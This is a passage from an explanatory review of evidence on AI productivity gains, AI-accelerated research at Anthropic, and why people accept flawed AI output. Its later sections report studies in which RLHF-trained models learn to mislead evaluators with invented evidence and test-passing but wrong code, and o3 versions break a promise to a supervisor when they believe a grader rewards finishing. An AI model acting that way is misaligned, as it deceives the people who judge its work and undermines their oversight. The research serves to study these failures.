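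Scientists' messages to ChatGPT show some of the effort that using AI output takes. On average, scientists followed up about one-third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for greater scientific expertise. Liao and colleagues treat this as a sign that scientists stay involved in the work. The one-third figure is not an error rate, because a scientist may follow up on a good answer to improve it. The other two-thirds of requests are just as hard to interpret, because the scientist may have checked the answer elsewhere, discarded it, or accepted it unchecked.

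许 reports that about 45% of those surveyed said time spent checking or correcting AI output limited its value. The same article quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. Liao considers the effect on ideas an open question because nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers or what they lead to.

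### More code, but few extra releases

In software, researchers can track what happens to work after someone has done it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

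Demirer and colleagues compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They measured how much each person's output changed from their own earlier average. The 180% refers to commits (saved bundles of changes) and combines separate estimates of 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents that work alongside the developer, and 34% for agents that work on their own. Looking at one kind of tool at a time is clearer. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

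| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, fit it together and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra review. In their model, if one stage produces A times as much as before and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage produces G times as much, where:

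G = [θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. If θ were 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Some of the decline may arise because AI agents tend to write wordier code, which inflates the line count without adding anything useful. The commit and release figures also cover partly different people, because a percentage change in releases can be measured only for developers who had already published some. Among Claude Code adopters, the commit analysis covers 17,346 developers and the release analysis only 2,800. The percentage change in releases also varies between tools, from 29% for Claude Code to close to zero for GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex.

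The tools were not randomly assigned, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro had no lasting increase in commits, while new users of Docker, a tool for packaging software, had a lasting increase of 23%. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 109% increase for agents.

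The number of releases is still only a rough measure of value, since one release may contain far more than another. Demirer and colleagues looked at app use in four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though only slightly in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and an app that someone builds for their own use can be valuable without any downloads.

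The adopters in the study started using their tools by December 2025. If later agents can review code reliably, review would be less of a bottleneck, and more of the gain in coding could reach users.

### When an accurate report of speed misleads

Self-reports are most likely to overstate value when people estimate how long their current work would have taken without AI. OpenAI's scientists made this kind of estimate. METR's threefold median may be similar, if respondents had their current tasks in mind. Both figures could be accurate about time and still overstate value, because they count as savings hours that nobody would have spent without AI. Under METR's assumptions, such a figure is an upper limit on the gain in value.

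Reports of hours saved can also mislead even when they are accurate, because time saved is worth much more at the stage that limits the whole process than at other stages. A scientist may gain seven hours and spend them on hypotheses that then wait for laboratory time. A developer may write code in an hour that used to take a day, while the next release still waits for a reviewer.

Speed is a better guide to value when people would have done the same tasks anyway and can use the saved time well. The tasks in the 2025 trial came closer to this situation.

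Questions about value avoid the problem of counting tasks that are now quick at the time they used to take, but respondents can only value their work as they see it. Suppose that two of the engineer's eight pull requests are worthless because of flaws nobody has noticed. Time measurements would still give an uplift of 1.33 on old tasks and 1.5 on new ones, and the engineer would still report that the day's work is 1.41 times as valuable. But only six pull requests are sound, so the value of the day's work is √(4 × 6) = 4.90 and the true uplift is 1.22, lower than all three figures.

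## How much has AI sped up research inside AI companies?

Anthropic reported that its code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but in April it judged that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Both could be right, because code is only part of a researcher's work, and a company needs more than researchers to build better models.

### Four figures from one company

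Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the effect of task substitution. Respondents could still misjudge how long the work would have taken, and Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

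It is also unclear what four times the output means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a literal reading, in which AI is worth as much to the company as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey used in the report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

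The second figure comes from Anthropic's records. Lines of merged code per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times the earlier level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

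Some of this code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were evidently useful, but the four-year estimate probably overstates their value, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

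For the third figure, Anthropic used its own models as raters. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This share is difficult to convert into an uplift figure. If Claude led 26% of the work by value, and people still produced as much as before in the work they led, total output would be 1/0.74, or 1.35 times the old level. But people also use AI in the work they lead, and some of the work Claude leads may replace work that people would have done.

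The fourth figure is Anthropic's judgement that, across the company as a whole, progress fell well short of doubling. Anthropic did not publish the method behind this judgement. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a document on the model's abilities and risks), it wrote that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

### From code to researcher uplift

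In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises. He presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

Kwa divides research into code, q_n, and everything else, q_o, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues. He assumes that the value of the research, Y, is:

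Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and METR's example of the engineer with documents and pull requests used the same function with β at 0.5. Now suppose that code output rises by a factor M and everything else stays the same. Researcher uplift, U, is the new value of Y divided by the old one, so q_o cancels out and leaves:

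U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is √8, or 2.83.

The function assumes that code can replace other work to a particular degree. Nobody knows whether that assumption is right for AI research, but Kwa's answer barely changes if it is wrong. If code is a poor replacement for other work, extra code would soon stop being useful, so researchers would spend less of the day coding. They could still have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed most of their coding time for other things. If code is a good replacement, researchers would code for most of the day, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same amount. The two cases give similar answers because a huge speed-up on work of limited use is worth about as much as a moderate speed-up on very useful work.

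| How well code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Speed-up in coding that would give 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well (2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| Very well (3) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa rules out elasticities below 0.5 because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the stages of software production. This is a somewhat different quantity, but using it in Kwa's model would mean that coding had become about 270 times as fast and took up 1.5% of a researcher's time. Either work at Anthropic is more flexible than that estimate implies, or much of the new code is not equivalent to the old.

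The answer is also stable partly by coincidence. It varies least with the elasticity when M is close to 7.4 (e²), and 8 happens to be nearby. If code output rose 40-fold, elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 would give uplifts of about 3.6, 6.3 and 11. The method would then require a good estimate of the elasticity, which nobody has.

Even at M = 8, the result depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers had spent coding. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. Uplift would be 1.87 if β were 0.3 and 4.29 if it were 0.7.

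### What would bring the estimate down

The calculation treats a line of code today as equivalent to a line written before 2025. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code, and uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. He thinks three other problems could lower it to below 2.

AI may use more lines to do the same thing. For the ten developers in METR's 2025 trial who finished tasks both with and without AI allowed, Kwa estimates that code was 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code per person at Anthropic by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase in real code and an uplift of about 2.1, or 1.84 to 2.08 in the version with two kinds of code. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a twofold rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the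 end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the baseline. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8. But he also thinks the problem could get worse, because researchers who no longer have time to read their code won't notice how bloated it has become.

Researchers may also be writing code that works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks, and a rewrite of a project's entire statistical method for a single check. His model accounts for diminishing returns on extra code, but researchers may write more low-value code than it predicts.

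Third, the model assumes researchers divide their time in the way that most helps their research. Some may write code because doing it with AI is fun. Suppose AI makes coding five times as fast, and a researcher enjoys it so much that coding grows from 50% of the day to 80%. Code output rises eightfold, since 5 × 0.8/0.5 is 8, but everything else falls to 40% of its old level. Uplift is then √(8 × 0.4), or 1.79, although anyone who looked only at the code would calculate √8, or 2.83. If the researcher had kept coding for half the day, uplift would have been higher, at √5, or 2.24.

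In a comment on a draft, Nate Rush, who co-led the 2025 trial, wrote that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times and "the argument falls apart". By Kwa's formula, 2.5 times as much code gives an uplift of 1.58. Rush agrees that a twofold researcher uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa put too much weight on a single measure.

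The estimate could also be too low, because the model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably given Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That conclusion seems defensible but uncertain, because his estimate of wordiness is enough by itself to bring uplift to about 2, and it comes from ten people who used much older models.

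### Why research as a whole speeds up less

Researchers at AI companies need computing power to test their ideas. If they come up with ideas three times as fast but have the same number of chips, some of the ideas will have to wait. To convert researcher uplift into the pace of research, Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood:

pace of research = U^0.55 × C^0.45

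C is the factor by which computing power has grown, and Kwa keeps it at 1 to isolate AI's contribution. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa uses this result to reconcile his estimate with Anthropic's judgement in April, although 1.77 is arguably not "well short" of 2.

Anthropic's survey is harder to reconcile with that judgement. By the same formula, a true researcher uplift of 4 would make research 2.14 times as fast. Unless the formula is badly wrong, the staff overestimated their gain in March, the company underestimated its acceleration in April, or the staff took "output" to mean something narrower than all their work.

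Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, sees an even wider gap between the two quantities in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She notes that a model's abilities depend on both better algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times the old rate for overall progress to double, though she allows a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, so researcher uplift has to be the square of that number, or 4 to 9. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she suggests that Anthropic may now need an uplift of about 10 to sustain a doubled pace.

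Cotra notes that her figure fits informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because self-reports of this kind have been far off before and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain. The calculation is more useful for showing that the required uplift depends heavily on what has doubled. Doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of 3.5 in Kwa's version, while doubling the rate at which models improve could require an uplift of 10 in Cotra's.

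### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has since examined the company's pace directly. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

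METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

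The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower number may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR could include unreleased models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

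METR thinks that factors besides AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's figure is close to Kwa's 1.77, but neither confirms the other because they describe different things. Kwa's describes the pace of research in the second quarter of 2026, and METR's describes how quickly benchmark scores have risen since October 2025.

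### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

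Readers can see how the benchmark estimate changes with the method, and they can disagree with METR about which method is best. They can't evaluate the 80% figure this way because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further, so readers can't check that finding either.

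Seeing the redacted material would not settle everything either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

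In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement is over a difference smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates. No available measurement can distinguish a 1.9-fold acceleration from a 2.1-fold one, so whether the models have crossed a threshold of exactly 2 is largely a judgment for whoever interprets the evidence.

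### Abilities that are harder to measure

Benchmarks need tasks that the newest models can't already do. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November 2026, Megan Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

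METR's update adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR had to estimate how long some of these would take a person, so their difficulty is partly a guess, like self-reported uplift.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks may not extend to the parts of research that lack a clear test. AI may still help with those parts, since a researcher might get something out of a weak first draft.

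Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The difference between models is more informative, provided the judge can recognise a better step that nobody took.

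### What worthless research would do to each figure

If an AI agent wrote a persuasive report that wrongly explained why a training method works, the researcher who asked for it would still count it as output in a survey. Any code written for the report would count in full towards the eightfold rise and would raise Kwa's estimate of uplift. Code review might not catch the error, because a program can run perfectly and still test the wrong thing.

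Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that Claude leads would probably rise too, unless the model doing the rating detected the mistake. The company's success rate for coding sessions, which reached 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, has the same weakness. A Claude model decides whether each session succeeded. It can check whether the user corrected the agent, but a user persuaded by flawed output has no reason to correct it.

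A wrong explanation would not raise scores on the benchmark index, because it does nothing to make the next model better. If researchers spent months and computing power on it, the scores would rise more slowly than otherwise. So METR's estimate, despite its wide range, is better evidence of real uplift than the survey or the code. If most of the extra research at Anthropic had been worthless, it would be hard to explain why the company's models were improving twice as fast.

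The index still can't show which projects were worthless. A company could produce a lot of convincing nonsense and still speed up, as long as enough of its other research worked. High scores can also mislead. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on training a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the strong model's potential, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

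More importantly, the index measures what models can do, whereas much alignment research is about what they would choose to do. If an agent wrote a flawed argument that a new model was safe, and everyone at the company believed it, the flaw would not lower the model's benchmark scores.

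## Why do people accept flawed AI output?

To measure how often people accept flawed safety arguments, researchers need to know which arguments are flawed. Most experiments on false acceptance therefore use problems with known answers, such as law school test questions, short programs and medical cases. These experiments suggest that some training methods make wrong output more convincing, and that people who use AI often check its work too little and overestimate how well they did.

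### How training for approval can reward errors

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgements to train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the reward model will probably fail to penalise it.

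Suppose a share c of the answers is correct, and a judge approves a share a of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Here f is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the judge approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If the wrong answers become more convincing and the judge approves 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70%, although no more answers are correct. If f stayed at 40%, the model would have to get 75% of its answers correct to reach the same approval rate.

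If the judge always recognises a wrong answer, f stays at zero and this shortcut doesn't work. A weaker judge may approve wrong answers that seem right. Training strengthens whatever earned approval, so the model can learn to give such answers without intending to deceive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training, using small models with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. The researchers could tell which answers were correct because several people had read each passage without a time limit, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

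For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests. This imitated how the evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study, where they mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

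The researchers then had people judge the models' output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The 35 people who evaluated answers to questions had three minutes for each one. The 10 students who evaluated programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False acceptance, before and after |
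|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. The false acceptance figures cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect a change in which problems it failed. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance, since an evaluator guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time.

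The evaluators did worse after the model was trained, even though they spent slightly longer on its programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more plausible evidence. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one example, the later program passed every test the evaluator had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

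Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable. The researchers did not test whether specialists, or people with more time, would have caught the errors.

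### When a grader and a developer want different things

Training may also teach a model to do whatever it believes will score well. This is hard to detect when the grader (the process that scores the model's output) rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows the grader then behaves just like one that follows the developers' wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of one training run, on thousands of invented documents to give them false beliefs. For one copy of each version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demanded honesty. For another copy, these preferences were swapped.

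The researchers then gave the copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

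The documents never described how AI systems behave, so the models weren't simply copying an example. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training. The increase therefore seems specific to the grader, although it was weaker in some evaluations.

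These results support part of the explanation for convincing errors. If a model produces what a grader rewards, and the grader can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the grading doesn't steer the model toward the correct one. But the grader in the invented documents was an automated program for scoring code, and the researchers did not measure whether any person accepted a wrong answer. The evidence also comes mostly from short coding tasks and a single training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

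### Why a good explanation can hide a bad answer

Clear, well-organised writing used to be a fairly good sign that the writer understood the subject. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, points out that a beginner using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, because the AI supplies part of the competence. Readers who still judge work by how clearly it is written and organised will overrate it.

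Help from AI can make this worse. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers, 70% of which were correct. Some had only the source document to check against, some had a tool that picked out passages, and others had supporting information written by a language model. The group with AI-written support scored 1.18 standard deviations lower at spotting wrong answers than the group with only the document. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with only the document would have beaten about 88% of those with AI-written support. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because people may have trusted the text because it was well written or because it spared them from reading the source.

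The content of an explanation matters too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of the answers a user judged correct that were actually wrong. In terms of the earlier formula:

false trust = (1 − c) × f / [c × a + (1 − c) × f]

Explanations that argued only for the AI's answer produced much more false trust than the other kinds, while those that gave both the answer's merits and its flaws produced the least.

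False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people approve 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, about 19% of the answers they approve will be wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, only about 3% will be. A more accurate AI can therefore make a careless user's work more reliable, even though the user is no better at catching errors.

### Trust that outlasts the evidence

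In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57. The correlation can't show whether trust made people less careful, but experiments that vary the AI's track record come closer to showing this. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments.

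In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, and got 49% of them right. Each student then discussed five questions with an adviser that was really GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. Depending on the student's group, the adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. Students learned the correct answer after each of these conversations. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the student's original answer.

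The adviser persuaded 95% of students when it had been right every time, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had never been right. In 24 conversations, a previously reliable adviser then argued for something false, and it still succeeded 96% of the time. Across all groups, the adviser was about as persuasive when it argued for false answers (82%) as for true ones (76%).

The conversations also made students much more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who got it right went from 51% to 47%. Students whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated it as unreliable, but they were still persuaded more often than the roughly 40% the researchers expected by chance.

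The experiment was designed to make persuasion easy. The last question was one the student had felt least sure about, and the adviser was trying to persuade. Ordinary assistants aren't usually told to defend false answers, so the success rates shouldn't be taken as typical. But people may trust AI advisers highly from the start, even without a long track record. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

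In other experiments, people could choose whether to consult the AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people solved puzzles with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. Accurate advice improved their results, but faulty advice left them less accurate than people without AI. Consulting the AI also raised their confidence, even when it led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own judgement.

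### How well people judge their own work with AI

Users who knew they had probably made several mistakes could go back and look for them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people know how well they have done when using AI. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants got an average of 13.0 right, compared with 9.5 for a large earlier sample without AI, but on average they thought they had got 16.5 right.

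Participants were also bad at telling which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same person, the correct one had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than guessing.

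Many participants had done little checking. Roughly three-quarters of their messages to ChatGPT were largely copies of the question, and the researchers classed 59% of participants as highly trusting because they described relying on its answers without much scrutiny. This was a reasonable way to get a good score, since ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the participants who used it, but it left them with little independent evidence of how well they had done.

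People overrate themselves without AI too, so a second study included an unaided group and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Group | Correct answers | Estimated correct answers | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 people with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 207 people without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, AI improved people's scores, but their estimates of those scores rose by about as much, so they were still nearly four points too high. AI users made fewer mistakes but were aware of a smaller share of them. They got an average of 6.7 questions wrong and thought they had got 2.9 wrong, while the unaided group got 10.3 wrong and thought they had got 6.4 wrong. These results support a narrower conclusion than the title of Aalto University's statement about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

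The bonus did not remove the overestimate. Payment may not make people admit uncertainty either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice had this effect even when it was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate.

Technical knowledge of AI didn't help people judge their own performance. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, those who reported more of it overestimated their scores slightly more (correlation 0.21). Skill in using AI may help people benefit from it, however. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned 179 students to study language models for at least nine hours over three days, either with ChatGPT or with other resources. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the other group 48%. The gain was larger for students who were good at prompting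 AI and checking its output, but neither grades nor previous knowledge of the subject clearly predicted it.

Students who preferred to learn with AI were only slightly more likely to have this skill (a correlation of 0.26), so enthusiasm is a poor guide to who can use AI well. The finding about skill is less secure than the random assignment might suggest, because Anand and Idan describe their measure of skill as self-assessed in one place and as inferred from behaviour in another. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without AI, compared with 9 from the group with it.

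### What a citation does to an expert

Experts are somewhat harder to mislead in their own field. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors who worked in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

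Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when people reconsidered their answers with AI. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the question a second time.

The passages made a large difference when a doctor disagreed with the AI. The table shows how often the doctors made the better choice in those cases.

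| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the AI was wrong and its sources seemed irrelevant, the doctors almost always kept their original answers. When a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think that some passages were about the right disease or drug but didn't contain the evidence needed to answer the question. A reader who checks only whether a citation is on the right topic could easily miss that.

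These rates are imprecise because the lower row has only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't control how supportive the passages seemed. Doctors who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read the passages more generously, so the passages may have seemed supportive partly because the doctors were already persuaded. Either way, asking these experts to look at the evidence did not reliably protect them from a wrong answer.

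### When people can tell good output from bad

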